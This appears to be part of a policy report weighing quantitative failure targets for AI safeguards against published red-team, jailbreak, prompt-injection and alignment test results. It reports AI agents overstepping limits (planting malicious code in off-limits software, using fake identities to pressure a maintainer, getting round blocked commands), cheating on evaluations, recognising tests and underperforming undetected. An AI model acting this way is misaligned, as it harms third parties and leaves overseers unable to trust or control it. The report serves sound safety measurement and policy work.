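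People who misuse AI models are in the saboteur's position. The problem takes a different form for alignment measures, because a model may recognise a test and act differently in it. Its behaviour in tests and its behaviour in real use then no longer come from the same distribution.

### Retrying until something works

A filter that fails on one try in 10,000 would be at the strict end of SIL 3 in the per-demand column. If an attacker makes n tries, each with an independent chance p of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

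1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Tries | Time needed at one per second | Chance of at least one success when p is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Under 2 minutes | 1% |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 63% |
| 30,000 | 8.3 hours | 95% |

For an attacker with 10,000 tries to have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the filter must fail on no more than about one try in ten million. Many attackers who share their methods pose the same problem as one persistent attacker. If the filter fails on one try in 10,000 and a hundred people make a hundred tries each, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets through, and that person can tell the other 99 how.

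Real attempts are seldom independent. Rewordings of one jailbreak may all fail together, while an attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on the model released in September 2026, allows for this by reporting some results by attacker budget, the number of attacks allowed. Automated attackers adapt as they go, and the model passes at a given budget only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attacks.

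The same document reports tests by the security company Gray Swan of *indirect prompt injection*, in which attackers hide instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page. Given 15 attempts at each scenario, the attackers had an estimated 8.5% chance of at least one success against GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. We can't tell from the 15-attempt figure how likely attackers would be to succeed with more attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, about 0.6%, then 500 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. If attacks always worked in 8.5% of the scenarios and never in the rest, 500 attempts would do no better than 15. A target therefore has to specify how many attempts the attacker gets.

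Developers can also limit the number of tries. Suppose each failed try has a 5% chance of getting the attacker's account banned. Against the filter that fails once in 10,000 tries, the attacker has a 0.2% chance of getting through before losing the account, and would need about 500 accounts to raise that chance back to 63%. OpenAI makes a similar argument about biological weapons in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6. It worries less about a single reply that gets past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help, which frequent refusals or bans would disrupt. The company describes this as a hypothesis.

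### After somebody finds a universal jailbreak

Retrying matters much less to an attacker with a universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found one for every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. Under these jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards. For anyone with such a jailbreak, the PFD is close to one until the developer fixes the weakness.

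A developer that watched only the average could miss this. If one dangerous request in 100,000 comes from someone with a universal jailbreak, the filter's overall failure rate rises only from 0.01% to 0.011%.

A more informative figure is the share of time during which the safeguard can be bypassed. If attackers find a new universal jailbreak an average of 60 days after each repair, and the developer needs three days to fix it, the safeguard can be bypassed about 5% of the time. If the fix takes 30 days, that rises to a third of the time. The calculation is the same as for the stuck valve, but attackers can know when the safeguard can be bypassed. How much they gain depends on how long the harm takes to carry out, as in Clymer and colleagues' simulation.

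Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it privately, so, as AISI points out, its developer cannot patch a jailbreak afterwards. Users can also remove the trained refusals cheaply and switch off any added filters. A PFD measured on the developer's servers would not apply to privately run copies.

Where developers do keep control, they change the safeguards so often that the distribution also keeps changing. OpenAI added new classifiers for GPT-5.6 and new refusal training for Astra. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An update can also make a model less safe. In OpenAI's tests with requests for severe biological help, GPT-5.6 Sol without its filters gave unsafe replies 5.7% of the time, up from 4.2% for GPT-5.5. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends regular reassessment because a safeguard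 that was robust enough at release can weaken as new jailbreaks appear, even if the developer changes nothing.

### Hours and dollars instead of failures

If a skilled attacker will get through eventually, measuring how much work that takes may be more useful than estimating a failure probability. AISI has done this since at least 2024 by recording how long its experts need to develop a universal jailbreak.

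| System | Type of misuse | Expert time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model A | Biological | 10 minutes | A publicly known weakness was enough |
| Unnamed model B, released six months after A | Biological | Over 7 hours | Experts had to devise a new jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours | The jailbreak worked on every malicious request tested |
| GPT-5.6 | Cyber | "Often" within hours | Testers could see how the safeguards judged each attempt |

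The first two rows come from the trends report, the third from The Decoder, a technology news site, and the fourth from OpenAI's documentation. Each result, such as "7 hours", shows that an expert with that knowledge and access can succeed in about that time, but not how much the time varies. Another expert of equal skill might need one hour or fifty. Without data on that variation, nobody can calculate the chance that an attacker will succeed within a given time.

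The rows do not form a trend either. Biological misuse is one of the best-defended areas, and the GPT-5.6 testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning, which real attackers cannot. The 40-fold difference between the first two models is better evidence that safeguards can improve, because AISI looked for the same kind of jailbreak against the same kind of misuse in both. But AISI warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, since the answers may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

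AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did. Seven hours of expert work could therefore support a claim that the safeguards deter casual misuse, but not that they would stop a well-funded group, which could afford an expert for a day. AISI itself defends safeguards mainly as a source of delay, reasoning that if the most capable models are well protected, society has time to prepare before dangerous abilities become cheap and widespread.

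Repair time is harder to measure than attack time, because somebody has to check that the repair works. After AISI broke the safeguards on GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated them several times, but according to The Decoder a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported, but AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones. If fixes are that narrow, a developer could fix each reported jailbreak within an hour and still be vulnerable to others. The best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's own automated search succeeded on 10% of hacking tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, but this result covers only that one jailbreak.

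Money is another possible unit for measuring resistance to attack. The security non-profit FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the cost for those two above $14,200.

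AISI had repeatedly defeated the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol's model family within hours. That result and FAR.AI's $14,200 figure can both be correct. OpenAI had since worked on the reported weaknesses, and FAR.AI deliberately used a basic set of attacks, while AISI's experts could watch the safeguards respond. But a buyer who saw only the $14,200 figure would view the product very differently from one who saw only AISI's result.

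### Naming the attacker

Nuclear security has had this problem for decades, because nobody can say how often armed intruders will attack a plant. Regulators therefore define the attackers in advance in a *design basis threat*, which specifies details such as their number, weapons, tools and knowledge, and whether an employee is helping them. The plant's operator can then assume that the attack takes place and estimate the chance that the fences, alarms and guards will stop it.

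An AI developer could state a target in the same form, for example that a person with a biology degree, $30,000, three months and no inside knowledge has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a defined set of dangerous instructions. This is a conditional probability, so it doesn't depend on how many such people exist, and a red team that fits the description could test it. AISI takes a step in this direction by recommending that developers name the threat actors and assumptions behind each safeguard requirement. Clymer and colleagues' safety case also defines an attacker, a novice with limited budget and patience.

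FAR.AI's results show how much the definition matters, since neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro has a single PFD that holds for both random and expert-guided attacks. For Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 attacks that FAR.AI assembled at random were universal jailbreaks (about 6%), compared with 385 of the 500 that experts guided (77%). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were about 2% and 46%.

The method makes a target meaningful, but it doesn't make a very small probability easier to demonstrate. If 20 experts who fit the description each spend three months on an attack and all fail, the 95% upper bound on the chance of success is still about 14%. The same problem applies to the two models that withstood FAR.AI's search. By the 3/n rule, if 1,500 independent attacks all fail, the success rate could still be as high as one in 500. At that rate, someone who tried another 1,500 would have a 95% chance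 of finding a universal jailbreak.

The definition of the attacker also goes out of date. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, any novice can use an expert's tool, and the safeguard may fail against someone it would have stopped the day before. A regulator would have to decide whether the defined attacker has access to everything on the internet, including material published after the test.

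Attackers can also choose which company to attack, as *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* notes. Suppose that three companies hold the defined attacker to a one-in-a-thousand chance of success and a fourth, with an equally capable model, does not. The attacker will use the fourth model. A target for one company's filter limits only the danger that company adds, so a regulator that cares about total harm would have to impose the target on all of them.

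### When the model recognises the test

Alignment measures pose a more basic problem than misuse safeguards, because there is no historical record of catastrophes from which to estimate a base rate. Developers have growing records of lesser misbehaviour, from which they learn what to look for. But after a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra attacked software that its instructions had put off limits, AISI observed that a full assessment also requires spotting failures that no earlier model has shown. It called this "an urgent and open technical question", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

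The failure may also be systematic rather than random. A badly aligned model could, for example, be disposed to seize resources whenever it has a real chance of keeping them. Every copy would share this fault, as with a programming error. The failure rate would be zero until such a chance arose, and then close to one.

Tests can detect a disposition only if the model behaves in them as it would elsewhere. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is in a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported in 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. Even one such rise shows that developers cannot measure it once and assume it will stay the same.

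Later figures show no consistent trend. OpenAI reports that in Apollo's tests, a version of GPT-5.5 stated that it was in an alignment test in 43% of samples, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo's figure for GPT-6 Astra is 41.1% when the model reasons at length. AISI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol found rates of 3.2% and 9%. Differences in the tests may account for much of this variation.

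These are also counts of what the models wrote in their reasoning, so a lower count could mean that a model recognises fewer tests or that it mentions them less often. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. It studied a "model organism", a model trained to show a problem so that researchers could examine it, in this case behaviour that depends on oversight. A judging program found signs of evaluation awareness in 6% to 23% of episodes with the ordinary versions of the model, but in at most 1% with the organism.

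Written reasoning may become even less useful. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can control its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to underperform in tests, it could do so without detection. This doesn't show that Astra is inclined to underperform, and OpenAI also found that it broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. But a failure probability that relies on test results has to allow for the ability to underperform undetected.

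Correcting the results for evaluation awareness is difficult because the error can go either way. A model that suspects a test may behave unusually well, or, as OpenAI points out, it may behave carelessly because it believes nothing real is at stake. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other language models simulated the entire setting, and the institute considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed this. The real rate of such attacks could therefore be higher or lower than the measured one. Models also misread tests. In one of Apollo's assessments, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples.

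The most promising remedy is to make tests out of ordinary work. OpenAI simulates the release of a new model by running it on tasks like those people give its existing models, and it found that GPT-5.6 Sol almost never reasoned about grading or monitoring in these simulations. For Astra, the company used more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. If a test of that size produced no failures of some kind, the 3/n rule would put the rate below about one in 18,000 tasks, which is a respectable failure probability for everyday lapses. But everyday coding seldom offers a chance to escape human control, so a model that misbehaved only when it had that chance would pass. OpenAI says in the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

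### Frequency or degree of belief?

"A one-in-a-hundred chance of failure" can be a *frequency*, meaning that the safeguard fails on one occasion in a hundred over a long series. It can also be a *degree of belief*, meaning how confident somebody is, given their evidence, about a question that has a definite answer they don't know.

A 1% failure probability can describe two different risks, which need different precautions. If a model has an independent 1% chance of failing on each task, it will almost certainly fail at least once over 1,000 tasks, and its developer can count the failures and learn from them. If evaluators are instead 99% sure that a model has no dangerous disposition, it will very likely never fail in that way, however many tasks it performs. But if they are wrong, every copy has the disposition, and running a second copy to check the first may not help.

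Testing can reduce a degree of belief only to the extent that a bad model would fail the tests. Let π be the evaluators' initial belief that the model has the disposition, and let r be the chance that a model with the disposition would recognise and pass every test they could devise. Suppose that a good model always passes, and that a bad model which cannot recognise the tests fails sooner or later. After an unlimited number of passes, the remaining probability that the model is bad is:

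πr ÷ (πr + 1 − π)

| Chance that a bad model would pass every test (r) | Remaining probability that the model is bad, starting from 1% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |

More tests of the same kind do not lower these figures. Evaluators who started at 1% and wanted to reach one in a million would need to be almost certain that a bad model could not tell it was being tested, and the evidence on evaluation awareness gives them little reason to be. They would do better to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, such as reliable readings of its internal workings.

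An alignment target could reasonably state a frequency for lapses that are common enough to be counted, such as exceeding the user's instructions, if it specifies the unit and the type of work. For catastrophic misalignment, it could state only a degree of belief. Nobody will ever observe the long series of comparable years needed to treat Russell's limit of one in a hundred million a year as a frequency.

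Nuclear engineers estimate the probability of accidents they have never seen by counting how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail and combining those rates in a model of the plant. The result is a degree of belief that rests largely on frequencies. Defenders of a numerical limit can cite this as a precedent, but alignment has no such list of parts with known failure rates. Russell himself said in 2024 that nothing AI companies were doing gave a quantitative guarantee of safety, and that none seemed possible while they built "giant black boxes" (quoted in Hardin, 2024, *AI Safety Index Released*). He regards this as a fault in the technology, possibly a fatal one, rather than a reason to drop the demand for a numerical limit.

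A target for a degree of belief would also have to say whose belief counts, what evidence they must consider and how to combine their opinions. Otherwise a developer could meet it just by being confident, and would learn only slowly from experience if it was wrong. If one company puts the annual chance of catastrophe at one in a million and its critics put it at one in ten, a year without a catastrophe is only about 10/9 times as likely under the company's estimate as under the critics'.

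## How do today's published failure rates compare with the proposed targets?

Most of the failure rates that AI companies and government testers have published for recent models lie between one in a hundred and one in three. Rates in that range reach SIL 1 at best on the per-demand scale of safety integrity levels (SILs). The lowest published rate, one in 10,000, comes from a test in which OpenAI attacked GPT-6 Astra with the same kind of automated attacker it uses in training. No measured rate comes near aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour or Russell's of one in a hundred million per year. Most of the tests also measure something quite different from what those limits cover.

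### The two limits that xAI set and dropped

xAI used to have numerical limits of its own. In the December 2025 version of its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, xAI (2025) set two criteria for releasing a model. For misuse, the criterion was "maintaining an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". The queries came from an internal set of biology and chemistry questions, some harmless and some restricted, which xAI had developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. For loss of control, it was "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a public test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

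xAI's limit of one in 20 falls within SIL 1. It is 50 times more lenient than the one in a thousand in the biological weapon example, and it applies to a single query, whereas the example's figure applied to an attacker's whole campaign. If failures were independent, someone who put 50 restricted questions to a model exactly at the limit would have a 92% chance of getting at least one answer. The limit is easy to test, though, because about 60 independent queries without an answer would give 95% confidence that a model meets it.

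xAI's honesty limit of one in two is harder to defend. It is too high for any safety integrity level (SIL), and a model that lied under pressure 49% of the time would pass. xAI chose the test because deceptive tendencies might make loss of control more likely, but it did not say by how much.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post about an earlier version of the framework with the same limits, calls those limits nearly meaningless because meeting them provides little evidence of safety. The post also criticises xAI for saying that the MASK results of Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, were not a serious concern because it did not expect the model to be widely used as a general assistant. The MASK limit contained no such exception.

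xAI (2026) removed both limits from the version that took effect on 30 June 2026 and put no other numbers in their place. It now promises to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, after allowing for safety margins. The company may still use numbers internally, but nobody outside can check a model against them.

### What other companies commit to

In December 2025, SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. It gave each company a percentage on 65 weighted criteria written by SaferAI's staff, with quotations and reasons for each score. Overall results ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, which SaferAI wants companies to express as a probability and a severity. Many thresholds used words such as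 "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

The marking scheme explains some of the low scores. SaferAI based its criteria on the framework by Campos and colleagues, which its staff helped to write, so companies lost marks for not following SaferAI's method. It also graded documents rather than conduct, and checked whether a commitment existed rather than how good it was, so a lax number might earn more than a careful description. But a company that matched its best rival on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

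SaferAI found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. xAI's change six months later fits that pattern. California law may encourage such changes, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. It is unclear what counts as a violation, but a breach of a limit of "less than 1 out of 20" would be much easier to prove than a breach of a limit described only as "acceptable".

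### Refusals and resistance to attack

xAI released Grok 4.20 while its numerical limits were still in force. In chat, the model almost never answered plainly harmful requests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports a violation rate of 0.00, which rises to 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the version, when the user adds a jailbreak. Because xAI rounds to two decimal places, the measured rate behind 0.00 could be as high as one in 200.

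The same model did much worse as an agent, when it acted through software tools instead of just answering questions. It complied with 30% of the requests in AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, and hidden instructions hijacked it in 33% of the attacks in another test, AgentDojo. Neither result broke xAI's one-in-20 limit, because that limit covered only biology and chemistry questions.

OpenAI reports far lower rates for GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's own tests with hidden instructions, the model resisted 99.79% of attacks, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell 18-fold, from one in 27 attacks to one in about 480. When users directly tried to override the developer's instructions, Astra resisted 99.99% of attacks, failing once in 10,000. Establishing a rate that low takes a very large test, because one failure in 10,000 independent attacks would still leave a 95% upper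 bound on the true failure rate of almost five in 10,000.

Outside attackers succeeded against Astra more often than OpenAI's own tests would suggest. From a set of 1,810 attacks, Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. If Astra failed independently on 0.21% of attempts, as in OpenAI's tests, that chance would be about 3%. The two tests used different tasks, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's figure is wrong, but it does show that the figure doesn't carry over to other attackers.

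### Whether models stay within their instructions

OpenAI and Apollo Research reported in 2025 that special training had cut the rate of scheming in their tests from over 10% to under 1%. Scheming means that a model covertly works against what people want from it. Each safety integrity level (SIL) covers a tenfold range of failure rates, so a tenfold cut is equivalent to moving by one level. Part of the cut may reflect evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested, rather than better behaviour.

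The newest figures compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra. The first five rows below come from OpenAI's system card, and the last is AISI's, as Help Net Security reported it.

| Test | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked command | Trying to get round a second model that had just refused permission | 5% | 0% |
| Access warning | Looking for a way past an error message or policy restriction | 64% | 19% |
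| Honeypot | Attacking the test's own machinery during an extremely hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Message board | Following improper instructions planted on the board | 52% | 0% |
| Office work, under OpenAI's default rules on seeking approval | Unintended results, such as unauthorised payments or leaked data | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Simulated supply-chain attack | Planting malicious code in off-limits software that other people use | 6.3% | 29.2% |

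Astra keeps to its instructions far better than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests, but does nearly five times worse in AISI's simulation. OpenAI's honeypot and AISI's simulation rank the two models in opposite orders, even though both check whether a model doing security work will attack something outside its task, and the testers had switched off the cyber safeguards in both. A regulator who saw only one of these results could easily approve the wrong model.

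Details of the simulation may explain part of the difference. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-5.5 ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. If a person had answered "no", the rate might have been much lower. But Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

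The zeros in the table are also less precise than they look. In the blocked-command test, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a gap in the set-up in 0.3% of runs, so OpenAI must have run the test at least about 300 times. If Astra had no failures in 300 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. OpenAI notes that the honeypot test covers only two planted targets.

The office tasks come closest to what customers do, although OpenAI made them deliberately tricky, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Even with the rules on seeking approval, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the cases that tested for them, or about one in 23. Those rules cut GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate of unintended results from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

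OpenAI's simulation of its own staff's coding work should be more realistic still. In it, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol on matched tasks. Moving up one SIL would take a 90% reduction. OpenAI describes the behaviour as very rare overall, but without a starting rate, the 53% reduction can't be placed on the SIL scale.

### Ten runs out of 122

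AISI also measured a failure rate on the live internet, unintentionally. In July 2026 it was testing seven models on simulated computer networks, where agents had to solve security challenges such as finding a protected piece of data. The testers gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs.

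In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The other two occurred in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5. The intervals below use Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions.

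| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 15% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14% |

The overall 8% reflects AISI's mix of models more than the rate for any one model. The intervals are also too narrow, because the formula assumes that the runs were independent, and they were not. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort.

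The test itself probably encouraged the behaviour. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. OpenAI adds that the prompt named several systems as out of scope but did not tell the agents how they could use the internet. Neither problem fully explains the behaviour, since some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

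The result also depends on what counts as a failure. AISI found no real-world harm, so counting only harmful outcomes would give 0 failures in 122. But it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. A target for an alignment measure should count the attempts, because that vigilance was not part of the model.

Milder rule-breaking seems much more widespread. A week before the incident, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

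### Agents that nobody is attacking

An agent can also fail with no attacker and no forbidden goal involved. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to define twelve measures of this ordinary unreliability. They grouped the measures under four headings:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs of a task give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost.
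- **Robustness:** how much performance drops when a tool fails, a data format changes or somebody rewords the request.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks a rule, such as one against destructive operations, and how much damage that does.

Each measure runs from 0 to 1. For consistency of results, an agent that succeeds on a task with probability p scores (2p − 1)². This score is designed to exclude ability, so an agent that always fails scores 1, as does one that always succeeds. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64.

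The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and the worst kind as 1. An agent that commits the worst kind of violation on one task in a hundred scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation on four tasks in a hundred. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because averaging would hide rare catastrophes, and they set a hard constraint against any deterioration in safety.

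Their main finding, from 15 models on two benchmarks, is that overall reliability barely improved over 24 months of releases, even though the models became more capable. The leading developers all had similar results. Resistance to attack can improve much faster, as OpenAI's 18-fold gain shows, perhaps because companies train for it directly. But a developer cannot assume that its next model will fail less often just because it is more capable.

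Rabanser and colleagues cite SIL 4 and aviation's one-in-a-billion figure as examples of requirements in other fields. However, their own scores are not failure probabilities, and they propose no target for AI agents.

### The rates beside the targets

| Failure probability | Published rates | Targets and limits |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 10 | Grok 4.20: 33% (hidden instructions) and 30% (harmful agent tasks). GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% (AISI's simulation) and 19% (access warnings). Mythos 5: 21% (live internet) | xAI's former honesty limit, 1 in 2 |
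| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% (Gray Swan, 15 attempts) and 3.0% (office work). GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.9% (live internet). Grok 4.20: 1% to 2% (chat jailbreaks) | SIL 1; xAI's former limit on restricted queries, 1 in 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% (hidden instructions, OpenAI's attackers) | SIL 2; the worked example, 1 in 1,000 per attacker |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | GPT-6 Astra: 0.01% (direct attempts to override instructions) | SIL 3 |
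| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | None | SIL 4 |
| Less than 1 in 100,000 | None | Aviation, 1 in a billion per hour; Russell, 1 in 100 million per year |

GPT-6 Astra appears in four of the six rows, and its failure rate varies by a factor of more than 1,000 depending on the test. The table is therefore not a sound basis for ranking models, let alone assigning them a SIL. For example, Grok's 33% and Astra's 0.21% are both failure rates for hidden instructions, but they come from different attacks on different tasks.

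The SILs in the right-hand column also overstate the models' reliability, because they use the per-demand ranges. If Astra faced 1,000 attacks a day and failed on 0.21% of them, it would fail about twice a day. That is nearly 9,000 times the maximum rate in the per-hour range for SIL 1, the least strict level.

None of the figures in the middle column measure loss of control, which is what Russell wants to limit. An agent that plants malicious code has exceeded its authority, but people can still shut it down. Nobody knows how many such incidents there would be for each loss of control, so nobody can convert a failure rate of 8% of test runs into an annual probability of losing control.

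### Why hard tests exaggerate and familiar tests flatter

Companies fill their tests with difficult cases because easy ones no longer distinguish between models. OpenAI builds its main safety benchmark from conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". If one conversation in 1,000 is as hard as those in the test, and a model fails on 5% of the hard ones and none of the others, its overall failure rate is one in 20,000, a thousandth of its failure rate on the test. But if it also fails on one easy conversation in 10,000, the overall rate is about one in 6,700, and most of its failures come from easy conversations, which the test leaves out.

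Testers also switch off some safeguards to see what the model does by itself. OpenAI's jailbreak results leave out the classifiers that would check the same conversation in the finished product, and AISI's simulation left out classifiers designed to block that kind of attack. Those results cover one layer of protection, and the whole system should fail less often.

The allowance for difficulty applies to accidents and everyday lapses but not to deliberate misuse, because attackers choose the hard cases. Someone with a jailbreak that works 8.5% of the time will use it on harmful requests, so that rate should not be discounted to reflect ordinary use.

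A low rate can mislead in the other direction if the developer already knew the attacks. OpenAI used automated attackers to write its fixed set of jailbreaks to defeat its earlier models. Suppose an old model and a new one each fall to 10% of all possible attacks, and an attack that beats the old model is no more likely than any other to beat the new one. If a test used only attacks that beat the old model, the old model would fail every time and the new one 10% of the time. The new model would look ten times safer even though the two were equally vulnerable. OpenAI reduces a related problem, that a model may have been trained on the test's attacks, by taking half of the jailbreaks from an attacker it kept out of training.

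Good results may also get worse with the next update. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted the conditions under which the two newer models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance".

Existing tests are weakest against failures nobody has thought to look for. Until July 2026, AISI had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people during its tests. It had not told the agents to avoid social engineering because the instruction had seemed unnecessary.

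## Is a target useful if nobody can show that it is met?

A target for an AI safeguard could be useful before anyone can verify that it is met. Nobody can show by testing that flight-control software fails less than once in a billion hours, yet the FAA keeps that figure, and manufacturers use it to decide which systems need the most care. How useful a safeguard target is depends largely on what happens when developers miss it or can't tell whether they have met it.

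### What a target can do without proof

Koessler and colleagues make the fullest case for setting thresholds in advance. They discuss limits on harm to society, but most of their arguments also apply to a failure target for a single safeguard.

A company that has spent heavily on training a model has a strong incentive to decide, once it sees the test results, that the risk is acceptable. If it named a figure beforehand, it must either meet the figure or openly change it, but this constraint can be weak. xAI played down one model's results on the honesty test and later removed the limit. An early commitment binds a company only if someone else has to agree to any change.

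Risk thresholds can also make a company's efforts more consistent, because very different risks can share a unit, such as expected deaths per year. Suppose that a company's capability threshold for hacking allows one expected death a year and its threshold for biology allows a hundred. Comparing expected deaths would reveal the mismatch, which is hard to see from descriptions of the two capabilities. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates would reveal it even without a risk threshold. Equal limits may not be the best use of money, though. If preventing one more death costs $1 million in biology and $100 million in hacking, the company would save more lives by setting a stricter limit for biology.

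Another advantage of a target is that the regulator doesn't have to choose the safeguards. The company looks for the cheapest way to meet the target, and the rule doesn't go out of date when better filters appear. But the regulator then has to check each company's risk estimates case by case, and Koessler and colleagues think it may need to produce its own. Each side lacks some of the information, since the company knows what its model can do and how people use it, while the government has intelligence about who might attack and how capable they are.

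A regulator that sets a target also has to say who bears the burden of proof, because that decides the outcome when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the target is one failure per thousand attackers, and the only evidence is 20 expert campaigns, none of which broke the safeguards. That result is consistent with a failure rate as high as 14%, which is 140 times the target. The model passes if the regulator has to prove a breach, but fails if the developer has to prove compliance.

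The same example shows that a target exposes a lack of evidence, which may be its most lasting benefit. A company could truthfully announce that 20 experts had failed to break its safeguards. That sounds reassuring, but anyone who knew the target could see that the company had run only 20 of the 3,000 campaigns it needed.

### Unreliable estimates and the incentive to lower them

Koessler and colleagues consider unreliable risk estimates the main argument against thresholds. There are few past incidents to learn from, the worst harms are rare, and researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. As with electricity, the maker of a general-purpose model also cannot foresee every use. They answer this last point by suggesting that a threshold could cover only single events that cause large-scale harm, where no other company further down the supply chain could be held responsible.

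Fixing the limit early gives a company more reason to adjust the estimate instead, and the estimate involves enough judgement to make a convenient answer look plausible. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate among outside assessors. For a biological attack, separate assessors could estimate how much AI helps someone come up with the idea, acquire the material, grow it, prepare it and release it.

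Dividing the work among assessors makes it harder for any one of them to aim for a particular total, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share, and the errors from that bias compound from stage to stage.

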